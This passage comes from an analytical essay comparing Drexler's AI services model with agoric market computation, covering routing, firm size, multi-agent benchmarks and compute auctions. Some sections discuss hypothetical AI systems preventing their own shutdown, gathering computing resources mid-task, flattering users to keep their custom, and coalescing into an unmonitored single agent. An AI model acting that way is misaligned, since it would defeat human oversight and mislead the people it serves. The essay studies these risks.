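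Drexler's distinction between a tropism and a will matters in practice because a planning agent might anticipate an attempt to shut it down and prevent it, whereas a plant growing towards a window does nothing to stop a gardener from cutting it. Drexler also calls it circular to argue that a diffuse system would turn itself into an agent in order to pursue subgoals such as avoiding shutdown, because only a system that was already an agent would have that reason.

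This defeats the claim that a large collection of services must have a single will. It is less effective against the argument from selection, which does not depend on that claim. If individual services can plan, versions that plan for their own continued use may attract more customers, and developers may copy them without noticing why they succeed. A tropism of the market could then become a goal of its components. Drexler says that no clear line separates rational planning from reactive behaviour shaped by blind evolution, so the distinction cannot guarantee that a tropism will remain one. A tropism can also do a lot of damage without becoming a goal, as his mention of theft and fraud suggests.

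Drexler's better reply is that developers are under pressure to save computation, which discourages scheming as well as irrelevant skills. Optimised components, he writes, will "have no spare time to daydream about world domination." This is a good answer to useless scheming, but the calendar assistant's awkward format is useful to the firm because it raises renewals. Similarly, a developer might train an adviser to be honest and then lose customers to a more flattering one, and Drexler expects competition to favour harmful but appealing advice unless something counteracts it. Bounding each task helps only if the people who choose between services also reward good performance of the task, not just continued use.

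### Agents that work for many hours

Drexler thought that people would have little reason to give up bounded services for self-modifying AGI agents, since separate services could do the things they want, such as driving cars and proving theorems. Alexander was not convinced, and thought that if services were less effective than agents, there would eventually be pressure to build the agents, though he reached no firm conclusion about whether services or agents were more likely. He also noted that people direct their own thinking by choosing what to read, whom to ask and which part of a problem to tackle first, and wondered whether systems that couldn't do this would fall behind.

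Some systems can now handle long tasks. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both general models from Anthropic. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model.

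METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the last figure is only a lower bound. A horizon is different from a running time, because a model may finish a 16-hour task much sooner. A model with a 16-hour horizon would also fail about half the tasks of that length. The tasks have to end, or nobody could score them.

These results therefore don't refute Drexler's claim about self-modifying agents with open-ended goals. He expected AI services to include stable, task-focused agents, and a model that spends hours on a programming job can be such an agent. But the results count against treating the translator as the typical service. One general model can now choose its own steps in work that would take a person days, and many clients will prefer this to dividing the work themselves.

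Longer tasks also weaken the argument that a bounded task gives a system no reason to seek survival or resources. A translation system has almost nothing to gain from running for another minute, but a system halfway through a two-day job will fail if someone shuts it down, and it may finish sooner with more computing power. The deadline still removes any reason to gather power that would be useful only after the job ends.

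Some work has no natural end. The owner of an online shop may ask a system to keep the shop profitable, which is a small-scale version of the money-maximiser. Drexler would divide this into bounded jobs, such as forecasting demand and suggesting prices, and leave strategy to the owner. He argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, and that people usually have time to make strategic choices themselves. This is convincing for a government planning its defence, where mistakes can be very serious, but less so for a shopkeeper with little at stake, who may be happy to stop reviewing the options.

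Dividing the work also fails if each job passes too much to the next. A pricing service that starts afresh every morning has a one-day task, but it can pursue a year-long goal if it inherits yesterday's notes, plans and unspent budget, and its owner judges it by the year's profit.

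## General ability from many specialised services

If each component does only a bounded job, the ability to do almost anything has to come from combining them. Miller and Drexler described general ability this way for markets in 1988, and Drexler did the same for AI services in 2019. Both designs therefore need a reliable way to match each task with a component that can do it.

### Intelligence in a market

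An agoric system doesn't need AI to work, but Miller and Drexler thought that building one might speed up progress in AI. Intelligence takes a great deal of knowledge, which is spread across many people, and encoding it in programs was slow in the 1980s. The computer scientist Mark Stefik had proposed a market in which programs would buy encoded knowledge from one another. Miller and Drexler thought this would reward sellers poorly, because buyers could pass the knowledge on without paying again. They preferred a market in the use of knowledge. For example, a software object that diagnoses engine faults could charge for each diagnosis without revealing its rules, and competition would eventually bring the price down towards the cost of the computing.

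Charging per use would also make it easier to combine programs. *Markets and Computation* gives the example of a simple program that uses five sophisticated ones. If the five owners charge for copies, the new program has to cost at least as much as all five together, even for a customer who rarely runs it. That customer would pay less if the owners charged only when their programs were used. Authors would then have a reason to write small specialist programs for others to build on.

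Miller and Drexler also claim that the system as a whole would become intelligent. They compare it to human society, where people with different knowledge, guided by market incentives, achieve things that would make any one person a "super-human supergenius". They expected readers to object that committees and crowds are often stupid, and they answer that nobody judges a person's intelligence by their intestines. They respond to the objection that individuals can do things that groups cannot by pointing out that Newton didn't speak Urdu.

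An intelligence test measures how well someone achieves goals that the tester has set. Miller and Drexler apply the same standard to a society or a market, asking how wide a range of goals it can achieve for people, and how quickly and efficiently. A society or market can do well by this standard without having goals of its own, and they expect that an agoric system typically wouldn't have any. They conclude that intelligence can exist without individuality, consciousness or will.

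### From society to the firm

This idea reappears almost intact in the AI services model, where general ability belongs to the whole set of services. In a 2018 talk, Drexler said that a base of technology is not in itself an agent. Because the idea doesn't come from ordinary software engineering, it is better evidence than boundaries or clients that the services model drew on agoric design. The idea could still have reached both works from another source. *Markets and Computation* cites Marvin Minsky's account of the mind as a kind of society, and Minsky chaired Drexler's doctoral committee.

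Miller and Drexler's main example was a whole society coordinated by markets, but when Drexler explains broad ability in 2019, he turns to organisations such as corporations, which employ specialists in chemistry, finance, engineering and customer relations. These people can train in parallel because their subjects depend little on one another. They can also work in parallel because running a chemical plant requires only a small part of what its chemists and accountants know. Unlike the global economy, which Drexler uses as an example elsewhere, a firm has managers and a plan.

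Drexler's high-level services use narrower ones, and developers already build this way. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers would combine components for vision, planning, speech recognition and conversation. He thinks it is confusing to start by imagining one system with every ability and then ask how to divide it. Separate components can also contribute what they have learned in other settings. A car trained only on roads will rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, but a model of human behaviour can learn about this from playgrounds.

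He also doubted that anyone could train a single system to do everything. In the 2018 talk, he asked what reward could teach one system organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and said he didn't think the idea was coherent. Large language models have since weakened this argument. Training one network to predict text has taught it a good deal of chemistry and Greek, though not how to control a tennis-playing robot. Developers now often start with a general model and make specialists by giving copies of it different instructions, tools and permissions, as Bouras and colleagues did with the four roles in CapScope. This is close to the approach Drexler thought confusing.

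Cost may keep specialists in use anyway. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. They suggest that general ability may first appear as a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents none of which is general, and they name Drexler's model as a precedent. In their example, one agent gathers company filings and market news, another extracts the figures, and a third runs code to analyse trends. A coordinating agent assigns these jobs and writes the final report, which no single agent could have produced alone. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) likewise recommends specialisation and coordination as a more attainable route to broad ability than building ever larger models.

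A single network can also divide labour internally. Drexler cites a translation system from 2017 in which a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of its thousands of small networks. These networks began with the same architecture and specialised during training. This supports his claim that specialisation is efficient, even for a task that looks indivisible. But a client can't consult one of these networks separately, replace it or use another to check its output. The pursuit of efficiency may therefore lead to specialisation without the separate services he wanted for safety.

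People also disagree about whether a set of specialists counts as generally intelligent. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that an "archipelago" of isolated experts would, because human expertise is also brittle and transfers poorly between fields. Drexler's stricter definition requires an open-ended ability to develop new services, so a fixed set of experts would not qualify, whatever its size.

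### How a client finds a supplier

In an agoric system, a client can leave the choice of supplier to a business agent. Miller and Drexler's example is a lookup table, which stores values so that a program can retrieve them by key. Programmers have many designs for such tables, and each uses memory and processor time differently. The choice could go as follows:

1. The client asks an agent that specialises in lookup tables to supply one, and says how it expects to use it.
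2. The agent compares the available designs at current prices for memory and processor time.
3. If the client's needs are unclear, the agent supplies a trial table that records how the client uses it.
4. The agent switches the client to another design if the savings would exceed the cost of switching.

The inventor of a new design can pay these agents to test it. A program could then start using a table invented after the program was written.

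The agent also needs to know which suppliers keep their promises. Miller and Drexler expected agents to look for suppliers with good reputations, because a blacklist fails if a bad supplier can easily adopt a new name. A newcomer could post a cash bond, which it would forfeit for poor work. Reputation services would buy from suppliers anonymously, as restaurant critics do, and sell their findings. A supplier that couldn't tell these services from other customers would have a reason to serve everyone well.

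Drexler has a different method for finding suppliers in 2019. A system represents each task and each service as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The numbers might reflect the kind of work, the subject, the form of the output and any limits on response time. Developers train the system to place each service close to the tasks it does well. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

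similarity = (t₁s₁ + t₂s₂ + … + tₙsₙ) / (|t| × |s|)

Here *t* is the task vector, *s* is the service vector, and |t| and |s| are their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and usually close to 0 when they are unrelated. A router (the component that assigns tasks) computes the vector for a new task, finds the nearest services and sends the task to one or more of them. This can work on a very large scale. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds.

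Drexler pictures services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks, with larger tiles for broader services. A task that falls in a gap between tiles goes to a service that builds services. This might be a metalearning system, which uses what it has learned from earlier training to train a model for the new task. If that fails, the task goes to broader research services that search for new architectures, training algorithms and data. Each fallback covers more tasks than the one before, but uses more resources and takes longer. Together, the fallbacks make the ability of the whole set open-ended. He thinks the picture of tiles would remain useful even if some other mechanism matched tasks to services better than vectors do.

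### One task routed both ways

Suppose a relief agency needs a flood map made from aerial photographs. Three numbers describe how much each task or service involves image analysis, geography and language, though real systems would use many more. The task's vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and three services are available. A usable map is worth 100 to the agency, which pays the price whether or not the map is usable.

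| Service | Vector | Similarity to task | Chance of a usable map | Price | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood mapper | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 95% | 60 | 35 |
| General image analyser | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 85% | 10 | 75 |
| Photo captioner | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 | 30% | 2 | 28 |

Every vector here has a length of 1, so the flood mapper's similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A router that uses only similarity chooses the flood mapper.

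A business agent would ask the services for their prices and get their success rates from a reputation service. It would then multiply each success rate by 100 and subtract the price. The general image analyser has the highest score, at 85 − 10 = 75.

The flood mapper costs 60 because several other agencies want it today. If they finish and its price falls to 15, its expected gain rises to 80 and the agent chooses it. If an evacuation within the hour depends on the map, the map is worth 1,000 and the agent chooses the flood mapper even at 60, because its expected gain is 890, compared with 840 for the image analyser. The similarity scores stay the same in both cases because they measure only how well a service suits the task, not what it costs, who else needs it or how urgent the job is.

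Miller and Drexler made a similar point about Enterprise, a scheduler by Thomas Malone in which computers offered estimated completion times but not prices. They imagined a theorem prover and a less important simulation that both prefer the faster of two machines. That machine has a special processor that greatly helps the simulation but hardly helps the theorem prover. The theorem prover has priority, so Enterprise would give it the faster machine. With prices, the simulation could pay the theorem prover to take the slower machine.

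Drexler allows routers to use criteria besides similarity, and a task's vector could include the agency's deadline. But the system computes each service's vector in advance, so it can't reflect current demand from other clients, which changes from hour to hour. A developer could add waiting times or prices to the score, and the router would then do part of a business agent's job.

The agoric method is weaker at finding suppliers. A business agent can compare only the offers it has information about, and Miller and Drexler leave the search for suppliers mostly to advertising and to agents that specialise in one kind of product. A vector search could give a business agent a good shortlist from millions of services, so the two methods would work well together.

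The two models also treat missing services differently. Suppose another client wants written descriptions of places based on maps, a task with the vector (0, 0.6, 0.8). The closest service is the photo captioner, at 0.64. If the router requires at least 0.7, it sends the task to a service that builds new services. In an agoric system, somebody would build the missing service if they expected enough customers to pay for it. Drexler notes that the first use of a new service requires data and computing power, but his routing scheme has no rule for deciding whether a request justifies using them.

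### Model routers and tool protocols

Some existing routers choose a language model for each query, and several resemble Drexler's scheme. *IRT-Router* (2025) uses the same program to turn queries and descriptions of language models into vectors. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) describes two other routers, CSCR and UniRoute. CSCR compares the query's vector with each model's vector and adjusts the cosine similarity for cost. UniRoute sorts example queries into clusters and records how often each model errs in each cluster, then weighs a model's record on similar queries against the model's cost. These records resemble reputations, although they come from tests rather than customers.

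*LLMRank* (2025) lets developers choose how much weight to give cost relative to quality. With a balanced setting, quality was 1.8% lower than that of GPT-4-1106, the strongest single model in the comparison, at about a twelfth of the cost.

*LLMRouterBench* (2026), which compares routing methods on more than 400,000 test instances using 33 models, is less encouraging. The models had complementary strengths, which supports the case for dividing work among them. But most methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. The methods also fell far short of an ideal router that always picks the best model for the query, mainly because they often failed to choose a model that could answer when the pool contained one. Changing the program that turns queries into vectors helped little. Matching tasks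 to suppliers therefore seems harder than Drexler's picture suggests, even with only 33 suppliers.

Good benchmark results may not reflect what clients want, either. *RouteJudge* (2026) points out that developers usually judge a router by whether it picks the model with the best benchmark score, although users differ in how much they care about quality, cost and delay. An agoric client expresses such preferences through what it is willing to pay. In the routers described here, models don't bid for work, and the routers don't commission a new model when no existing one fits.

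Tool protocols supply another part of both designs, the standard interface. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives AI applications a common way to connect to outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) gives agents a common way to communicate with each other. Tomašev and colleagues consider such protocols critical to a patchwork AGI, because they let agents discover and combine one another's skills. But these protocols don't determine which tool to call. Often a language model chooses by reading the tools' descriptions, which the suppliers write. The model then relies on the suppliers' own claims, without the independent reputation services that Miller and Drexler expected.

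Agents that can reach one another may still work together badly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) treats coordination as an ability separate from skill at particular tasks. A team with complementary skills can outperform each of its members, but in practice teams of AI agents have serious trouble communicating and pursuing the same goals. The paper cites OpenAI researchers who ran thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems and reported that agents trained together easily settle into working independently instead of dividing the labour.

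### Whether the services form one agent

If a system of services becomes generally capable, it might become the single agent that Drexler hoped to avoid. Part of his reply is that there is no single correct way to combine several agents' utilities, because multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten doesn't change any of its choices. Suppose one service gives plan X a utility of 1 and plan Y a utility of 0, while another gives X 0 and Y 2. Adding the utilities favours Y, by 2 to 1. If we multiply the first service's utilities by ten, the total favours X, by 10 to 2, although both services would still make the same choices.

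Drexler adds that rational agents may interact in ways that leave all of them worse off than they could have been. Clients can even benefit from conflict between services, for example when one proposes plans and another criticises them.

These arguments show that a collection of services need not be an agent, but they don't show that it can't become one. The same is true of his point that a client can consult competing services separately. A company can pursue a strategy even though a customer can speak to two of its departments separately. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that organised groups can be agents. Tomašev and colleagues apply this to AI and suggest that a group of AI agents may have motives distinct from those of its members. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives fully automated corporations as an example. It also suggests that such groups could emerge from a market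 in AI services without anyone designing them, and cites Drexler's 2019 report in support.

Drexler accepts that people could combine services into a unitary AGI agent. He also warns that services coupled together could behave like agents without anyone planning it. He recommends research on how to design stable and transparent systems, and on what any systems that did behave like agents could do.

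The risk probably depends on how the services are connected, so the change of example from a society to a firm matters. In the financial report example, the coordinating agent holds the overall goal, assigns the work and receives the results. If it also kept its plans from one report to the next and chose its own next project, the group would act much like a single agent, even though each specialist still did a bounded job. A market without such a coordinator has no obvious place to store a shared plan.

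The firm's structure may suit AI systems better than it suits people. *From AGI to ASI* observes that human organisations need many layers of management partly because people can exchange only so much information. AI agents can communicate much faster and may all be copies of one model, so an AI chief executive could deal with every employee directly.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that the change could be sudden, because a better coordinator might combine skills that a network of agents already had. It could also go unnoticed, since developers mostly test one system at a time. They propose tracking tasks that groups of agents can do but no member can do alone, and watching for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily. Both would require records of which services call which, and these may be hard to assemble if the services have many owners.

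## How large each service should be

Specialised services can divide the same work in different ways. One service could write a whole financial report, or thirty could each write a page. In 1988, Miller and Drexler left such choices to competition between software objects. Drexler's later model has no market of that kind, and several critics expected a few large systems to be more efficient than many small ones.

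### Firms inside the computer

In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. Without those costs, freelancers coordinated by prices should outcompete any organisation in which managers give orders. *Markets and Computation* attributes these transaction costs to advertising, negotiation, accounting and the difficulty of establishing trust. Inside a firm, a manager can give an instruction without negotiating, and one department can hand goods to another without an invoice.

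Miller and Drexler expected software objects to face similar overhead. For very small jobs, even simple accounting uses more computing than it saves. For somewhat larger jobs, accounts help a planner, but negotiation still takes too much computing. Large jobs can justify both. Suppose accounting takes 1 unit of computing per job and saves 2% of the computing the job needs, while negotiation takes 20 units and saves a further 5%. Accounting is then worthwhile for jobs above 50 units, and negotiation for jobs above 400.

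| Cost of job | Saved by accounting | Saved by negotiation | Worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Neither |
| 200 | 4 | 10 | Accounting only |
| 10,000 | 200 | 500 | Both |

Small objects can reduce the burden of negotiation by joining together. A hundred jobs of 10 units each make one order of 1,000 units, and negotiating over that order uses 20 units to save 50. Miller and Drexler therefore expected small objects to form "firms" with low-overhead rules for dividing their income. Some objects might also be too simple to trade competently by themselves.

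Competition pushes services toward the right size, so nobody has to work it out in advance. If someone invents a way to negotiate that uses only 5 units, negotiation becomes worthwhile for jobs above 100 units instead of 400, and firms that reorganise to take advantage of this will undercut those that don't. Miller and Drexler expected computational markets to consist of "islands of central direction in a sea of trade."

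This kind of competition leads to the cheapest service size, which may not be the safest. This mattered little for the simple software objects of 1988, but it matters a great deal for Drexler's model, which is meant to reduce the risks of very capable AI.

### Size without a market

Drexler expects services of many sizes. Specialised training has advantages, and he also doubts that any single network architecture would be best for choosing Go moves, recognising faces and translating English into French. When tasks are matched well to services, it is also less urgent to broaden each service.

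Merging the parts wouldn't remove the complexity. In Drexler's view, a black-box system that took over a complex, varied task would have to reproduce the task's structure internally, where people couldn't see it.

These arguments explain why some boundaries between services are natural, but not when to stop dividing them. One service could translate a contract, or separate services could handle its legal terms, grammar and layout. An agoric system would stop dividing services when the extra transactions cost more than the division saved. Drexler's account of matching tasks to services has no equivalent rule.

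In practice, the companies that build AI would decide how large each service is, and they compete in the ordinary human market. They pay for computing and engineers, but may pay for only part of the damage if a system harms outsiders. A company might therefore build one large system because it was slightly cheaper, even if several small ones would be much safer. So Drexler's expectation that work will stay divided among services depends on division being efficient as well as safe, and much of the dispute has been about efficiency.

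### Hanson's comparison with firms

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Robin Hanson defended the expectation that AI services will be fairly narrow. He uses "lump" for a large set of tasks that would be done much less efficiently if split among several services. A lump is worrying if its tasks are so broad that it could do serious harm when driven by the wrong values. Hanson had previously argued that innovation is rarely lumpy enough for one small project to suddenly overtake the world, and he reads Drexler as making a similar argument about tasks.

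Hanson says most scholars today don't expect unregulated firms to become as large as Marx and Engels predicted, with a monopolist dominating each industry and these monopolists then merging into a few firms that ran everything. He points to economic research on whether firms should make things or buy them. A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its central decisions, or when a useful contract with an outsider would be hard to write. A carmaker might design its own engines and buy its tyres, for example. Without such reasons to be big, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

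He adds that beginners typically overestimate how easily they can build large unstructured software, and that even the best machine learning systems of 2019 had a lot of structure. If large AI firms are dangerous, he would start by removing other incentives to grow, such as taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them, and the fixed costs of complying with regulation.

The history of firms is a good reason not to assume that everything merges, but it is weaker evidence about AI models, because a firm's size doesn't determine the size of the models it uses. A firm can run hundreds of small models, or rent the same large model as hundreds of other firms. Firms are also limited partly by their people, who can absorb only so much information and may not share their employer's aims. Model developers face different costs, since training a model is expensive but copying it is cheap. The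 structure inside machine learning systems doesn't support Hanson's argument much either, because people can still use a highly structured system as a single unit.

### The case for larger systems

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, whom Hanson quotes, drew the opposite lesson from machine learning. In computer vision and language processing, training one system end to end, from raw input to final output, had worked better than a structured approach. Shah accepted that services would come first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single agent to outperform the services at most tasks once somebody could build one.

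Drexler argues that end-to-end training is compatible with services, because each trained system still has a limited scope. Developers can train a translator end to end without also teaching it to drive. This argument is weaker the more one round of training can cover, and one round has turned out to cover far more than he expected.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher whom Hanson quotes, argued that more powerful services are harder to keep safe, but less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He thought many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments on the report, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how one service for understanding an idea and another for writing an essay would share that work.

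Ngo objected to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each part of an advanced AI does and how it communicates with the others, because divisions that a system learns for itself may work better. He pointed out that if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and calling a system a set of services wouldn't be reassuring. Drexler agrees that a black box hides its division of labour, and sees this as a reason not to build one. But developers may build one anyway if it performs better.

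Ngo also expected many services to need the same abilities. Suppose ten services each need general language skills, which take 100 units of training, and a different specialized skill, which takes 5. Training the services separately takes 1,050 units, while adding ten specialized skills to one shared model takes 150. Drexler's argument for central learning, in which one developer pools the experience of a fleet of cars, also relies on using the same learning many times, so it could equally support a large shared model.

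Ngo also worried about the service that coordinates the others, which would need a broad understanding of the world and might need to make very long plans. Broad knowledge alone isn't a problem for Drexler, since the translation service in his model already has it. Ngo guessed that Drexler would handle the long plans by dividing the coordinator into bounded services too. Their disagreement would then be about how well a divided coordinator could compete.

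Gwern Branwen objects to a different division, in which AI systems only compute and people approve and carry out actions. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argues that such "tool AIs" will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents that use reinforcement learning, act for themselves and learn how to learn. Branwen bases this on the claim that all problems are reinforcement learning problems, in which a system must find the actions that lead to good results. For instance, an agent that reads medical scans could order a second scan from another angle, see whether it helped, and get better at deciding when to order one, while a tool has to work with the scan it receives.

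The services model gives up less than a pure tool does. Drexler allows stable agents for particular tasks, so a service could order scans within a budget and send its records to a developer, who would use them to train the next version. This captures much of the benefit of learning on the spot, but more slowly. In 2023, Drexler added that language models had acquired broad knowledge of the world with little or no learning through action. That is a good reply about where knowledge comes from, but it is less convincing about skill at long tasks, for which developers now use reinforcement learning heavily.

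### What language models changed

In 2019, expecting a separate system for each job seemed natural. In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander compared services to cars, cranes and guns, separate machines that do what evolution had to fit into one human body. He wrote that a service that ran presidential campaigns could no more design a rocket than Photoshop could run a spreadsheet.

People now use one language model to translate and summarise documents, answer medical questions and write software. When Drexler reassessed his report in 2023, he acknowledged that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but he still thought the abstract model fitted the facts quite well. His original definition supports this view, because it covers what a service does and leaves open whether the same system also does other things.

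Drexler conceded more about unitary agents. In 2019, he had argued that AGI agents would be more complex than services because their designers would have to compress many functions into one system. He now said that language models had weakened this argument significantly but not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents would be more valuable or safer than task-focused systems working together.

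Drexler also found a new argument for specialisation, that general ability makes it easier. Developers can adapt a general model to one task, and the adapted model can be cheaper, more reliable and better at that task. He expected the leading language systems to combine several models as well.

This keeps the specialised services but changes the reason for expecting them, since developers no longer need them to build general ability. Developers can also leave a model general, and probably will when specialising it isn't worth the effort.

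### Single agents and teams

Researchers have since measured what dividing the work costs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- agents that worked independently before a final step joined their answers
- agents directed by a coordinator
- agents that debated as equals
- agents with both a coordinator and some direct discussion

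The study used nine language models and six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations in all. Teams and single agents had the same tools and prompts, and matched computing budgets.

The team with a coordinator is the closest to Drexler's high-level service, which delegates to narrower ones. Its results varied enormously.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a coordinated team |
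|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can follow news and regulation while others read company filings and assess operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, agents make objects through steps that depend on earlier ones. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A multi-agent team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used part of its budget on messages about them.

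These results support Drexler's claim that loosely connected work suits specialists and Ngo's claim that some tasks don't separate well. They also fit the economists' account, in which firms keep closely coordinated work in-house and buy in the rest.

Kim and colleagues measured something like Coase's transaction costs, although no agent paid another. To match a single agent's performance, independent teams needed 58% more tokens (the units of text a model processes), coordinated teams needed 285% more, and teams that combined a coordinator with direct discussion needed 515% more.

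They also derived a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to help when a single agent succeeds at less than about 45% of the tasks, and to hurt when it succeeds at more. A capable agent leaves less room for improvement, but the overhead remains. The rule is rough, since the coordinated team did badly at command-line work even though the single agent's success rate was well below 45%. The strongest models in the comparison date from 2025, so if the rule holds, newer ones should gain even less from teams on the same tasks.

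*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on customer service. The agents followed a written policy while serving simulated airline, retail and telecoms customers. The team had three members built from the same model: one planned and spoke to the customer, one used the database and one advised on policy. Yang and Shi ran about 7,950 conversations and limited how much text each system could generate.

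In the main analysis, the team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's (95% confidence interval: 12 to 44 points lower). The team did worse by 13 and 22 points in the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a gain. When Yang and Shi removed the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens. It also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, which was the main reason to use a team. It often ran out of budget or failed to act.

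But this team had a serious flaw, which Yang and Shi acknowledge. The planner never saw the specifications of the database tools, and when it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not repeat the full experiment with it. Dividing the work this way hid the tools' interface from the planner as well as their internals, so a better-designed team might do better. Still, dividing work does carry this risk, because somebody has to decide what each part needs to know and may get it wrong. The results also depended on the choice of simulated customer, and in one case changing it turned a tie into a ten-point gain for the team.

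Other comparisons that Yang and Shi review also tend to favour single agents when computing is matched. In a 2026 study by Tran and Kiela, the single agent was best or tied at every budget except the smallest. However, researchers who added a specialised verifier to an airline agent improved its reliability by 6 to 12 points, but they did not hold computing equal. An extra component may therefore be worth adding if its job is well chosen.

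### One model in many roles

These experiments test only part of the services model, because the main comparisons used teams made up of copies of one model. The copies start with the same knowledge and differ only in their instructions and in what they read during the job, so dividing a job among them adds overhead without adding expertise. Drexler's 2019 argument was about specialists that had learned different things. A team of those might gain more, since models show complementary strengths in router benchmarks.

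Developers who build models separately can limit what each one knows as well as what it may do. Copies of one model may also share errors, which makes them less useful for checking one another.

Even so, using one model in many roles is safer in some ways than giving one agent the whole job, because each copy can have its own permissions, as in CapScope. Neither Kim and colleagues' main comparison nor Yang and Shi's measured this benefit, because they scored success at ordinary tasks, not resistance to attack. A team of copies that performs slightly worse may still be the better choice for moving money or changing medical records, but the overhead is probably wasted when summarising a report.

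The savings from shared training favour large models, but they don't require every copy to have broad powers. An accounting firm could rent one large model and still give the copy that reads invoices no authority to pay them.

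## Prices and what the services model puts in their place

However people divide work among AI services, the services have to share processors and memory, and somebody has to pay to build them. Agoric systems use prices to allocate computing resources and to fund development. Drexler's services model has no internal prices, so it needs other ways to do both.

### Four jobs for one number

Suppose a mapping program pays a lookup service 3 units for every address it finds. That price does four jobs:

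- It reports what a lookup costs, so the mapping program can compare the service with other ways of finding an address.
- It helps to allocate resources, because programs that value a lookup at less than 3 units leave the service free for others.
- It pays the author of the service, if the 3 units include a royalty.
- It helps to decide which software survives, because the service needs income to pay for its memory.

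*Markets and Computation* distinguishes a program's competence, which is what it can do given enough resources, from its performance, which is the time and resources it uses. A module's interface normally covers only competence, so a programmer can learn from it that the module sorts lists, but not that sorting a long list takes an hour. Miller and Drexler proposed prices as an interface for performance, so that a client could know what a service costs to use without knowing its internals.

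Prices inside a machine can also guide decisions outside it. If memory inside the system consistently costs more than new memory chips would, the owner should buy more chips.

### An auction for processor time

Objects need some way to arrive at prices before any of them is good at trading. *Incentive Engineering* therefore sets out simple starting rules. Miller and Drexler compared these rules to scaffolding and expected better ones to replace them.

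Miller and Drexler write that selling processor time is "a bit like trying to auction wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd." A process can't do anything, including raise its bid, until the processor runs it. If each slice of time simply went to the highest bidder, a process that bid too low could wait forever, unable to detect that it needed to bid more.

Miller and Drexler proposed raising bids automatically. A process chooses a starting bid and a rate of increase, and can then sleep while its bid rises. Before each slice of processor time, the auction house runs the highest bidder and charges it the second-highest bid. If the going price is about 60 units, a process that starts at 0 and adds 2 units per slice will run after about 30 slices. If it keeps bidding this way, it will get about one slice in 30. A more urgent process could add 6 units per slice and get about one slice in 10.

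When the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders don't need to estimate what others will bid. Suppose a slice is worth 10 units to a process. If winners paid their own bids, the process would have to estimate the next-highest bid and go just above it. Under the second-price rule, it does best to bid 10. It then pays 7 if the next bid is 7, and if a rival bids 12, it loses a slice that would have cost more than it was worth.

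The auction also tends to move work that can wait into cheap periods, because a slowly rising bid is more likely to win when the price is low. When hardly anyone is bidding, the price falls almost to zero, and even trivial work such as tidying files on a disk becomes worth doing. A process with a deadline can buy time in advance, and it pays less if it accepts any slice within a certain period, because that leaves the seller some flexibility.

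The auction house limits starting bids so that waiting processes eventually run. Once a bid rising at the fastest rate passes that limit, no new bid can overtake it.

If every process starts its bid at 0 and chooses the fastest increase, the processes take turns as they would under a round-robin scheduler, except that they pay for their turns. The auction allocates time better than a round-robin scheduler only if some processes adjust their bids to the value of their work.

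When one object requests a service from another, it gives the second object access to an expense account to pay for processor time. The requesting object can limit its spending by opening a new account with a fixed sum. For very small processes, keeping accounts would use more computing resources than it saved, so *Incentive Engineering* suggests charging at random moments. If the system checks once every 1,000 time slices on average, and bills whatever is running for 1,000 slices, each process pays the right amount in the long run and most slices need no accounting.

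Another way to save effort is to do the accounting later. Terry Stanley suggested that a group of objects could record how they used the machine during the day, then replay the work at night with detailed accounts and daytime prices. As *Markets and Computation* explains, the objects could use the results to make better choices the next day.

### Rent, retainer fees and caching

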